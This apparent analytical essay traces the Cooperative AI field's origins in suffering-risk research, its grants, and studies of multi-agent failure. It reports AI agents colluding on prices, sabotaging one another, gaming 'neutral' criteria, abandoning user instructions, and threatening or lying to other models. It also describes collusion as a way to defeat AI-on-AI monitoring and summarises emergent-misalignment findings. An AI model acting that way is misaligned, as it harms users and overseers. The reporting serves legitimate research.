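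The report has 44 authors, including people from both lines of work behind Cooperative AI. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) led the part on conflict together with Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, who had both helped write *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Caspar Oesterheld and Vojta Kovařík, who had argued about surrogate goals in 2021, led the part on commitment. The project began in 2023, when CAIF's researchers held discussions with members of the British government's AI safety taskforce. Some of the case studies came from a hackathon they ran with Apart Research the same year.

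### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate, and how far the agents' goals agree:

- **Miscoordination:** agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together.
- **Conflict:** agents have different goals and reach an outcome that they could have improved for at least one of them without making any of them worse off.
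- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

This definition of conflict is much broader than the everyday one. It covers war and extortion, but also several companies emptying a lake of fish because each catches as much as it can, even though none of them has threatened another or tried to bargain.

To illustrate miscoordination, the team trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Both then drove on a simulated two-lane road while an ambulance came up behind them. GPT-4 Vision described the scene to each model, which chose a simple action such as changing lanes. The two models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

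A developer who tested either model among cars from its own country would probably have found nothing wrong. But the experiment made a clash very likely because the models had learned opposite rules and could not agree on one beforehand. Agents that share a goal can usually solve such problems by talking, as the hunters in the stag hunt can. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to matter less as AI improves, except where agents have no time or means to communicate.

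They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals. Better AI could make both problems worse by removing practical limits on selfish behaviour. For instance, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its owner decide later where to eat. Few people would go to that trouble themselves. If many assistants did it, restaurants would turn customers away while their tables stood empty.

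Some of the evidence on conflict comes from GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. They tested 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Leibo and others at DeepMind had been studying this kind of social dilemma since 2017, but the agents in GovSim could also discuss the problem in words.

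As an example of collusion, Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onward. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The station owners need not have planned this, because an algorithm can learn from experience that undercutting a rival doesn't increase profits.

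Collusion also matters for AI safety because many proposals for controlling powerful AI use one system to check another, and these fail if the two systems work together against their human overseers. The field had set out to make AI more cooperative, and it therefore had to expand to study how to prevent collusion as well.

### Seven risk factors

The same failure can have several causes. Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that make failures more likely, but stress that the list is incomplete and its items overlap.

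| Risk factor | How it causes harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | Some agents know things that others don't, and may have reason to hide or distort them | A trading agent trained to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders |
| **Network effects** | Errors spread through connected systems | News articles lost accuracy as a language model rewrote them again and again |
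| **Selection pressures** | Training or competition favours harmful traits | Over several "generations", Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents fell from about 70% |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents react to one another in ways that spiral out of control | The US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes in May 2010; trading algorithms probably didn't start the crash but contributed to it |
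| **Commitment and trust** | Agents can't make believable promises, or they bind themselves to something dangerous | The Soviet Union built a system to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated |
| **Emergent agency** | A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has | Moderation bots could together shift the political views of a social network's users, although each bot has a harmless task |
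| **Multi-agent security** | Attackers can combine several agents, or target the links between them | Two models together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while each alone succeeded in less than 3% |

The team tested the network effect themselves using 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as a version for teenagers, and tried to answer the questions after each rewrite. It answered about 96% correctly at first, but under 60% by the eighth version.

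Hammond and colleagues present this as evidence that networks of AI systems can spread falsehoods and bias. But counting correct answers doesn't distinguish false statements from omitted details. A human editor who rewrote a story eight times in eight styles would lose some facts too, and the experiment had no human comparison.

Emergent agency has the weakest support. It is the only factor without a case study, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents. They instead illustrated the idea with termite colonies, which build mounds very well even though a single termite may be unable to build one.

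### Threats without suffering

Hammond and colleagues still address the concern with threats that led the s-risk group to study conflict. Their discussion of conflict warns that AI could make extortion easier and more common, for example by uncovering private information about people or by attacking the AI systems that act for them. Their discussion of commitment repeats the older warning that commitments can support threats as well as promises.

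Their example of ransomware shows how closely the two are connected. A criminal who has locked a company's files earns more if the company trusts him to unlock them after it pays. So a reliable promise, which usually helps people cooperate, makes this threat more profitable.

Binding commitments are also dangerous when the agent is mistaken. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system. Removing humans altogether would make a threat to retaliate more believable, because nobody could back down, but it would also leave nobody to correct a false alarm.

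Hammond and colleagues want to limit where AI systems may make commitments and to keep humans involved when the stakes are high. They also suggest building agents that can renegotiate commitments when circumstances change, and giving agents permanent identifiers so they can build reputations. Agents could also use reputation to support threats, but to become known for carrying out threats, an agent must accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect reputation to help cooperation more than coercion. Their proposal is an attempt at differential progress on cooperation, which means making faster progress on skills that raise joint welfare than on skills that also serve deception or coercion.

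Hammond and colleagues also mention safe Pareto improvements as a way to reduce conflict by giving agents objectives other than their owners' true ones. They describe the idea in a single sentence and don't use the name "surrogate goal".

Another passage resembles the s-risk group's worry about malevolence. If developers train agents to compete where one agent's loss is another's gain, the agents may become vengeful or spiteful, and might harm a rival even when this also harms them. Clifton contributed to this part as well.

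But Hammond and colleagues do not discuss suffering as a harm. In their section on ethics, they cover inequality, misinformation, unfairness, privacy and responsibility, but not whether AI systems could themselves be victims. They explain in a footnote that the "welfare" of a group of agents means how far the agents achieve their objectives, not their wellbeing. They mention human extinction and other existential catastrophes only briefly, as a more speculative subject, and say they aim for "more concrete examples at a more modest scale".

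Hammond and colleagues wanted to illustrate every risk with a real event or an experiment where they could. That may be enough to explain why s-risks are missing, since nobody can do this for suffering on a cosmic scale. The same preference made their examples of threats smaller, because there are plenty of cases of ransomware but none of an AI threatening to create millions of suffering minds. They were flexible about this, though, and included emergent agency without a case study. Much of the reasoning about commitments is recognisable from Clifton's 2020 agenda, but a reader who didn't know that agenda would have no way of telling that part of the reasoning came from research on suffering.

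### Agents with different owners

Hammond and colleagues' main recommendation was to test AI systems together. Developers usually test each system alone, although it will interact with others once in use. They wanted tests of whether agents collude, manipulate one another or jointly get around safeguards that stop each agent individually. They also wanted studies of how well such tests predict what happens outside the laboratory.

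They also called for secure ways for agents to communicate, and for methods that let agents reward one another for cooperating. Researchers had tried these reward methods mostly on simple learning agents in small games. Finally, they wanted help from other fields, such as finance, where stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices move too fast, and law, where lawyers will have to decide who is liable when no single system caused the harm.

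Testing agents together is hard when rival companies own them, because each company may want to keep its product secret. Hammond and colleagues therefore suggested that governments could help arrange joint tests.

In early 2025, groups of advanced agents were still rare outside controlled settings such as automated warehouses, but AI companies had good reasons to make them more common. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, splitting a long task among agents working in parallel brings benefits too large to ignore. Anthropic's Claude Research already coordinated several copies of one model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all advertised for experts in multi-agent systems.

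Agents that work for the same user can still get in one another's way, but the user can give them new instructions. When the agents have different owners, no one person can instruct them all. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent reach a deadlock, each owner controls only one agent and may not understand what went wrong, and nobody is responsible for the system as a whole.

This was the main justification for a joint funding call that the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) announced on 11 June 2026 with Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The call offered up to $10 million in total, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the text of the call, acknowledges that most groups of agents still work for a single person or organisation. But it says that agents from different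 owners are beginning to meet on shared digital infrastructure, and that making each model safe separately is not enough.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) goes further and predicts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another. The company wrote that it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. It now worried that large groups of agents might suddenly develop new collective behaviour, such as an unpredicted burst of economic activity, and that researchers had no tools to measure or monitor such changes.

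Researchers could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious projects, with funding lasting one to two years in either case. The full amount would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or about 33 at $300,000. Companies could join a project but not lead one. Applicants also had to explain why commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem they wanted to study.

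The Cooperative AI Foundation listed four priority areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic environments for testing many agents, such as virtual marketplaces or workflows that cross several organisations.
- **The science of agent networks:** how abilities emerge in groups of agents, how networks fail, and how to detect dangerous properties that no single agent has.
- **Agent infrastructure:** whether systems for identity, reputation and commitment hold up under stress.
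- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor agents that are already in use and to limit the harm they do collectively.

The third area includes commitment, but the short descriptions of the four areas do not mention threats. The descriptions are mostly about large populations of agents, where harm can occur without anyone intending it, whereas Clifton's examples usually had two sides, each trying to gain an advantage over the other.

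Three papers inspired the call. The first was the report by Hammond and colleagues. The second, Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, considers what would follow if very capable AI emerged from a network of specialised systems, each with its own tools, data and memory, rather than as one powerful machine. Safety tests of the individual systems could then miss risks that arise from the network as a whole. The third, ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, proposes technology that would let agents make secure contracts without an intermediary, so that many independent agents could work together without a central authority.

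The contracts are a practical version of the commitments that Clifton and Dafoe both wrote about in 2020. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind had explored a related question in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which considers a future where agents trade with one another too fast and at too large a scale for humans to supervise directly.

The call also lists Clifton's agenda and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* among its predecessors. Dafoe's team had not cited Clifton in 2020, but six years later the company where most of that team had worked was a partner in the call.

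Applications closed in August, and the partners expected to announce the awards in the autumn. No list of recipients seems to have appeared by early December. But Apart Research had already named the first two tracks of its *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), planned for early November, after the call's first two priority areas.

### Groups of Claude agents

Some of the best evidence on how current models behave together appeared in August 2026, while the call was still undecided. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents worked, competed and traded. The experiments produced examples of all three failures in Hammond and colleagues' classification, and one fairly successful case of teamwork.

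In the successful case, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They could discuss their work on a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Agents that worked alone, each on an assigned section of code, found 21.

The comparison makes the group's advantage look larger than it is, because the group processed about four times as much text and roughly half of its finds lay outside the core code, to which Anthropic had restricted the independent agents. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at about the same rate for the same amount of processing. The better argument for teamwork is that the two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so each found many that the other missed.

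The agents had more trouble when they depended on one another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. To change the shared program, an agent had to submit a proposal and get it merged. In groups of 80, agents using Sonnet 4.6 made 876 proposals and those using Opus 4.6 made 980, but few were merged, often because they clashed.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more of their proposals, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

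To study conflict, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model, for four hours each. A run counted as a truce if all three copies agreed on a solution. Otherwise one copy won by force, all but one gave up, or the dispute continued.

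Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. But both Mythos models sometimes won by force before making peace, so greater ability did not always make the agents gentler.

Each agent had orders to convert the whole program, so they could not divide it between them. Some Mythos 5 agents compared how well the program ran in each language and kept the better version, a solution that resembles the simulated war in Clifton's agenda.

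But the agents still had to choose what to measure. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and it won. Clifton had found the same difficulty with bargaining rules. The losing agents also gave up their users' instructions when they accepted the result, which a user might consider a sensible compromise or a failure to do the job.

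The agents colluded with very little encouragement. Between three and eight of them sold goods that cost each the same amount, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched a public list of prices and matched one another to the penny.

Copies of a model also tend to try the same thing at the same time, which can overload the resources they share. In one run of another experiment, agents trying to use a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. Each agent had a reason to send requests often, but together they made the system almost useless.

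Groups could also reason worse than individuals. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, so to choose correctly they had to share facts that only one agent had and take them seriously. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17–36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

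Anthropic concluded that good coordination does not come naturally with greater intelligence, and that nothing suggests these failures will fix themselves. Its own results are more encouraging, because the newest models did best at making peace, sharing code and pooling information. Anthropic suspects that agents settle disputes more easily if they consider what the others want, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider this. It did not compare models on the pricing game, so it is unclear whether newer models collude more or less.

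All the agents were Claudes, and those in a group usually ran on the same model. Agents from different companies would probably make fewer identical mistakes, as Anthropic expects, but they might also find it harder to understand or trust one another. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the mixed populations the funding call was meant to address.

### How the reasons changed

| Date | Text | Main justification |
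|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Clifton's agenda | Powerful AI systems may fight or carry out threats, with catastrophic results |
| December 2020 | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | People and machines miss opportunities to improve their joint welfare |
| May 2021 | Commentary in *Nature* | AI needs cooperative intelligence to fit well into society |
| February 2025 | *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Interacting agents can cause harm that tests of single systems don't reveal |
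| June 2026 | Joint funding call | Agents from different owners are starting to meet, and market forces won't solve all the resulting problems |

The shift in emphasis from danger to opportunity during 2020 reflected a difference between two groups of authors, not a change of mind. The later shift back to danger happened within CAIF. Its founders had wanted to improve the cooperative intelligence of AI, and the 2020 paper organised the field around four capabilities that agents need for cooperation. Hammond and colleagues organised it around types of failure, and said they had almost entirely left out the benefits of multi-agent systems. Their project began in 2023, so the change happened between then and February 2025.

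By June 2026 the expected timing had also changed. Clifton wrote about transformative AI that did not yet exist. Hammond and colleagues thought large numbers of interacting agents were imminent, and the funders of the joint call described them as already beginning to appear. This shift gave people with no interest in the distant future a reason to care about the subject, though it is unclear whether it explains the new funders better than the name does.

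CAIF used its gentlest language around its launch, and by 2025 it was publishing work on extortion, military escalation and automated nuclear retaliation, so these changes can't be explained simply as a friendly name concealing an alarming subject. Suffering did not return along with the other dangers. It was already missing from the introduction to Clifton's agenda, so the s-risk group had stopped using suffering to introduce this research before CAIF existed.

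## Does work under the new name still reduce suffering risks?

Some of this work probably does reduce s-risks, but CAIF has spent little of its money on projects mainly about coercion or spite. It has spent more on research on how agents learn to cooperate, which reduces s-risks only if it prevents catastrophic conflicts that AI systems would not have avoided by themselves. The s-risk group has questioned how often such research will do that, and now does much of its own research on something else.

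### What the grants are for

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had published summaries of twelve grants by the end of 2024 and added five more in July 2025. The table lists each grant under one subject, based on the main aim in CAIF's summary. It converts pounds at $1.30, euros at $1.10 and Swedish kronor at 10 cents.

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threats, bargaining and commitment** | 6: Conitzer; Gerstgrasser and Parkes; Jaques and Levine; Taylor; Hatz; Doshi-Velez | $1.46 million | 40% |
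| **Coordination and learning to cooperate** | 7: Foerster and Schroeder de Witt; Hadfield-Menell; Khan; Halpern; Barfuss; Kleiman-Weiner; Vinitsky | $1.12 million | 30% |
| **Governance and group decisions** | 2: Procaccia; the Stockholm peace institute | $0.27 million | 7% |
| **Other (measuring or judging cooperation)** | 2: Gerstenberg and Sadigh; Chakraborty and Wellman | $0.85 million | 23% |

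The 40% share for threats, bargaining and commitment is a generous estimate. A third of that money is the grant that helped start Conitzer's laboratory, which works on game theory in general. It is included because CAIF describes its purpose as avoiding "catastrophic cooperation failure" between AI systems. Doshi-Velez's project is also included, but it studies bargaining between people in humanitarian crises. Without these two grants, the share falls to about 20%. Only Hatz and Taylor work mainly on coercion or spite, and their grants add up to about $160,000, or 4% of the total.

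But a project can be relevant to threats without being mainly about them. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University received $150,974 to build agents that quickly learn the habits of new partners. The project will test the agents in Welfare Diplomacy, a strategy game, and check whether other players can exploit them. The contest Hadfield-Menell ran also tested bargaining and commitment.

The count leaves out four grants that CAIF had made in 2025 but not yet described, and everything since, including the joint call with Google DeepMind and others.

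Michael Wellman has received money from both an s-risk fund and CAIF. In October 2021 the CLR Fund, which pools donations for work on s-risks, gave the University of Michigan $251,060 for his research on designing and testing agents that bargain. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, the fund's managers hoped the project would draw machine-learning researchers' attention to bargaining problems. They disagreed about how valuable this would be but decided it was a bet worth taking. Three years later, CAIF paid Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty to measure how cooperative AI agents are, including how creative and competent they are at promoting others' welfare. This project measures success at cooperation broadly, whereas the earlier one dealt with a specific way cooperation can fail.

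### Measuring coercion

Sophia Hatz's project comes closest to the original concern with threats. Hatz received 639,830 kronor, or about $64,000, to measure how well AI systems can coerce others and to model the risks at different levels of that ability. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in its summary that strong coercive abilities could cause large-scale harm if people misuse them.

Hatz also leads a working group on AI governance at a centre for nuclear disarmament. Uppsala University's *International AI Governance* lists deterrence among the group's subjects and Allan Dafoe among its advisers. Nuclear deterrence raises a problem much like Clifton's, because a state threatens something terrible that it would have little reason to carry out once the threat had failed.

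But the summary mentions misuse by people, whereas Clifton was mainly concerned with AI systems that threaten each other. It also doesn't mention suffering. A good measure of coercive ability would still help with Clifton's problem, because developers could use it to see whether training had made a model better at threatening others.

### Skills that serve both promises and threats

One objection to Cooperative AI is that it could make threats worse. Commitments can support threats as well as promises, and an agent that understands others well can also work out what they fear most. Dafoe and colleagues raised this objection themselves in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They defined coercion as trying to get something from others through threats or force, and accepted that AI systems might become better at it as a by-product of learning to cooperate. They also thought that cooperation and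 coercion were hard to separate. A contract, for example, works partly because each side agrees to face a penalty for breaking it.

They nevertheless proposed the hypothesis that large improvements in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance if many parties share them. They gave three arguments:

- Cooperation benefits the people who cooperate by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that often will not outweigh this.
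- If everybody gets better at coercion, the gains mostly cancel out, just as two chess players who both train may be no more likely to beat each other than before. Gains in cooperation add up instead.
- In both evolution and human history, large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic or rival ones.

The argument about cancelling out is weakest for the threats that s-risk researchers worry about. Dafoe and colleagues conceded that it works best when coercion only moves wealth from one agent to another. They relied on deterrence to answer destructive threats, noting that leaders with nuclear weapons have become much less aggressive towards each other. But the argument that conflict could lead to s-risks concerns the cases where deterrence fails, which may be rare and still matter more than all the others.

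A skill can also do good on average while making the worst outcome more likely. Suppose better negotiators reach extra agreements worth 300 units, but the chance that someone carries out a threat that does 10,000 units of harm rises from 1% to 2%. This adds 100 units of expected harm, so the skill is beneficial on balance. Anyone who weights suffering from the threat more than three times as heavily as the gains from agreements would judge the skill harmful.

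CAIF's policy of differential progress is meant to deal with this problem. To count as cooperative, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a skill has to raise welfare in a wide range of environments. Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested some candidates:

- Talk that costs nothing and binds nobody may favour cooperation, because an agent that gains nothing from listening can stop.
- Hardware that verifies what an agent has observed would help honest agents more than liars.
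- Contracts between several parties may be safer than devices that let one party bind itself alone.

The example of two systems dividing 100 units shows why the last distinction matters. If only A can commit to its demand of 70, and B sees that it has done so, B yields and takes 30. Both end up better off than if they had fought, which would have left them with 40 units between them. But if B can also commit to its demand of 50, and both commit at once, they fight. The ability to commit helps or harms depending on who has it and when they use it, and a funder controls neither once the research is public. A contract that takes effect only when both sign avoids this danger, although A and B would still have to agree on its terms.

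Several of CAIF's grants are hard to place on one side of the line:

- Akbir Khan's project was about influencing how an opponent learns. This can steer both agents away from an outcome that is bad for both, but it could also teach the opponent to give in.
- Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine planned to measure negotiation and deception in the same set of tests. Developers could use such tests to catch deceptive models or to train better ones.
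- Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes studied a "leader" who commits to a strategy before the others act. The project is meant to encourage cooperation among the others, but A was also a leader when it took 70 units.

CAIF can still apply its policy by preferring safer topics. But it has not said how much potential for coercion is too much, and it says researchers have not yet fully defined cooperative skills. Hatz's project could provide part of what is missing. It started about four years after CAIF's launch, when most of the other grants in the table had already been made.

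By 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation had worded its mission more cautiously. It wanted people to be able to "understand and control the extent to which" AI systems cooperate, which allows for cases where they should not cooperate.

Dafoe and colleagues had also asked whether researchers could test how inclined AI agents are to coerce others. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) describes such a test, in which one model manages another that refuses to do a task. The test records whether the manager makes threats and whether it lies about the result. The results differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither made threats nor claimed a success they had not achieved. This is useful evidence about what models do unprompted, but it doesn't show how well they could coerce someone if a user told them to, which is closer to what Hatz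 wants to measure.

### Would capable AI systems avoid conflict anyway?

Research on cooperation reduces s-risks only if it prevents conflicts that would otherwise have happened. Clifton admitted in 2020 that very capable systems might solve their bargaining problems on their own. Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni returned to this doubt in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), a series of Alignment Forum posts on conflict involving artificial general intelligence (AGI).

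They argued that such work makes a difference only if very capable systems would sometimes fight despite the losses it causes, and if alignment research does not already achieve the same result.

The optimistic view starts from Fearon's explanations of war. Suppose two countries again dispute a territory worth 100, and war would cost each of them 20. The first country has an 80% chance of winning, but the second thinks the chance is 60% and offers half the territory. The first expects 80 − 20 = 60 from war, so it refuses. The second gets 20 − 20 = 0 on average from the war. If the first could prove its strength, the second would give up 70 and keep 30.

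A human government may be unable to prove its odds of winning a war without revealing its military plans. AI systems might be able to, for example by letting a program that both sides trust inspect the plans and report only the odds. If they can also make binding promises, they have removed the two main causes of war that Clifton's agenda identifies.

Powerful AI systems might fight anyway, for several reasons. The first ones may meet before they have reliable ways to inspect each other. They may also commit themselves before learning what the other side has done. And some may have goals that include harming their rivals.

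Intelligence does not prevent conflict caused by spite. In the threat game from Clifton's agenda, if the Threatener carries out its threat, it loses 2 and the Target loses 10. A Threatener that cares only about its own losses would rather not do this. But if it values each unit the Target loses at a quarter of a unit of its own, it gains 2.5 from the Target's loss, which outweighs its own loss of 2. It would carry out the threat even if the Target had nothing to offer, and no exchange of information would change its mind.

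Alignment might not prevent such conflicts either. An AI that faithfully serves a vengeful owner will be vengeful on the owner's behalf, and one with a reasonable owner may still make a binding commitment before the owner has thought about the consequences. Alignment is also not always necessary, because an AI that escapes its makers' control will be less dangerous to other agents if its training has not made it spiteful.

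The group's plans followed this reasoning. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, it had begun evaluating surrogate goals, ways to prevent a preference for conflict, ways to prevent races to commit, and advice for people who oversee AI training. It also wanted tests to detect when language models become capable of catastrophic conflict.

For someone who aims to reduce s-risks, the argument lowers the value of much of what CAIF funds. If agents will learn to share resources and adapt to strangers as they become more capable, then teaching them earlier matters mostly until they would have learned it themselves. CAIF asks whether anyone else would do the research, but it would also have to ask whether the AI systems would solve the problem on their own. Mia Taylor's project on spite does well by that standard, because a very intelligent agent can still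 be spiteful.

In Anthropic's experiments of August 2026, newer models made peace more often, which partly fits the optimistic view. But the agents had no reason to threaten anything their rivals deeply cared about.

In January 2023, 20 months after CERR made its commitment to CAIF, the s-risk group was still working out how multi-agent research would reduce s-risks. That month, CLR paid Martin £26,000 to link current work of this kind to s-risk scenarios. The CLR Fund had already paid Martin about $78,000 for 15 months of work, starting in July 2021, on the connection between this research and catastrophe. The fund's managers explained that it was very unclear which concrete failures the agendas by Clifton, by Critch and Krueger, and by Dafoe and colleagues were supposed to prevent.

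### CLR after 2021

CLR had warned at the end of 2021 that it might struggle without CERR. A year later it ran short of money. It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%, and its staff took voluntary pay cuts. These cuts gave it enough money for six months. It wanted at least $750,000 more to extend that to nine months and give it time to apply for a large grant.

The Center on Long-Term Risk cited only "recent events" as the cause. The most likely cause is the bankruptcy of FTX, where CERR had money stuck. CAIF, which the Center had helped set up, was more financially secure over the same period because CERR had made it a four-year funding commitment.

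In 2022 most of CLR's research was about conflict between AI systems. Clifton led a group of seven on the subject. Three others worked on different topics, and one of them left for OpenAI early that year.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now organises most of its work around two agendas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on "model personas", the characters that language models take on. Its research page lists 14 publications from 2026, nine under the personas agenda and five under safe Pareto improvements. A few names recur, mainly Anthony DiGiovanni on bargaining and Niels Warncke and Maxime Riché on personas, which suggests that the research team is still small.

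The work on personas concerns malevolence more than conflict. In one study, Warncke and others trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Some gave such answers in up to half of cases. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

CLR's researchers also helped develop a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove it afterwards. In a simple test, every training example was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The researchers hope that a model can similarly learn a useful skill from imperfect examples without becoming malicious.

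CLR introduces the personas agenda by saying that its mission is to reduce s-risks. So the group has kept its original aim, but most of its publications are no longer about cooperation between AI systems.

CLR also gives much less money to others than it used to. Between the start of 2025 and March 2026, its fund made three grants totaling less than $8,000. In 2021, it made larger grants to several individuals, including $81,000 to Nisan Stiennon for theoretical work on what it means for two agents to cooperate.

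### Macroscopic Ventures

At the end of 2023, the EA Forum described Macroscopic, then called Polaris Ventures, as funding academic subjects including game theory, decision theory and population ethics. By April 2026, its entry was instead organised around conflict, misuse of AI and AI welfare, which resemble the s-risk group's own list of dangers. The EA Forum gives cooperative AI as an example of how Macroscopic tries to reduce "existential risks from conflict", and does not mention suffering.

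Macroscopic's profile on Idealist also lists animal welfare among its aims, so cooperative AI is one of several causes it supports. It has also funded s-risk research directly through its grants to CLR. If it came to think that CAIF's work did little to prevent catastrophic conflict, it could pursue the same aim in other ways.

### What s-risk researchers say about the field

In 2022, while asking donors for money, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said it had helped build the field of Cooperative AI, which it said was meant to address failures in a world with several powerful AI systems. It cited its paper with Dafoe on agents that disagree about fairness. CLR was describing the field's purpose rather than evidence of its effects. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left for OpenAI, wrote in support that AI cooperation and s-risk reduction were both high priorities on almost any ethical view.

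CLR also had a more unusual reason to value cooperation. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many agents who reason much as we do. Our decision to cooperate would then be evidence that they will too, as with the twenty people who receive Hofstadter's letter, even though we can never communicate with them. CLR concluded that this would make it much more important for AI systems to cooperate with agents whose values differ from their own. The conclusion depends on rejecting causal decision theory, so it is unlikely to persuade most of the researchers CAIF funds.

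CLR does not seem to have published an assessment of CAIF's grants, and its more recent writing offers only indirect evidence. Taylor applied to CAIF for money to study spite, so at least one researcher at CLR found CAIF's programme useful. But CLR's work on conflict now concentrates on safe Pareto improvements and on stopping AI systems from making rash commitments. Few of the projects in CAIF's summaries are mainly about either topic.

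Clifton is in the best position to change this, as a trustee of CAIF and a grantmaker at Macroscopic. In 2025 Clifton and three others published *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which develops the idea of setting aside an action's distant consequences when one cannot tell whether they will be good or bad. The paper argues that this favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future. It is about ethics in general, but if its conclusion is right, it weakens the case for working on s-risks at all, whether CLR or CAIF pays for the research.

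## Did the new name bring the legitimacy and the money?

The name "Cooperative AI" probably helped the field grow, but less than the relabelling account implies. According to that account, the name brought in the first money, won over academics and attracted later funders. These are separate claims about different people with different reasons to join. The evidence is weak for the first claim, mixed for the second and mostly against the third.

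### The first $15 million

The new name probably did not bring in the first money. That came from CERR, which does not seem to have been reluctant to support research on conflict between AI systems before it was described as research on cooperation. Its president chaired CLR's board, and CLR already relied on CERR's support.

It is harder to explain why a donor who worried about s-risks would commit so much, about eight times CLR's budget for 2021, to a broader field.

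One possible answer is that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had few ways to spend more money well. CLR wrote in its review of 2021 that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as building capacity, or so uncertain that they needed more research first. Founding a charity to expand a research field is one way to build capacity. A programme as broad as the one Dafoe and colleagues had described could also use far more money than research on threats alone, because many more people were qualified to work on it. The programme may well have increased the sum, but it would probably have done so under a less appealing name too.

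### Academic participation

Some evidence suggests that the new name attracted researchers who had kept away from the s-risk group. CLR had found that academics misunderstood the word "suffering". Its two introductory seminars on s-risks in early 2021 had about 15 participants each, whereas CAIF received some 350 grant applications in 2024. But most of this difference could be due to the money, since CAIF was offering research grants, often worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

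Several academics had also worked with s-risk researchers without the new name. By the time of the first Cooperative AI workshop, Thore Graepel had written a paper with Tobias Baumann, and Vincent Conitzer had worked with Caspar Oesterheld. In 2021 the University of Michigan accepted money for Michael Wellman's research from a fund whose stated purpose was to reduce s-risks. The same year, two workshops at NeurIPS accepted CLR's paper with Dafoe on agents that disagree about fairness. One was the Cooperative AI workshop, but the other was about machine learning in strategic settings, so the paper also interested people outside the new field.

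Most of the researchers CAIF funded were already studying multi-agent systems or something close to it, so the new name didn't draw them to the subject. It did give them a workshop, a foundation and a reason to read one another's papers. That may matter a good deal to a young field, but it isn't enough to support the relabelling account.

CLR is the clearest case of relabelling. In December 2020 it planned to build a field around "bargaining in artificial learners". A year later it called its research on the same problems "our work on Cooperative AI" and reported that it had started to collaborate with various people in the field. Adopting a name that those people had invented probably made it easier for the s-risk group to approach them. But the document in which CLR used the name opens with its aim of reducing "the worst risks of astronomical suffering", so any new collaborator who looked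 CLR up would have found that aim.

### Later funders

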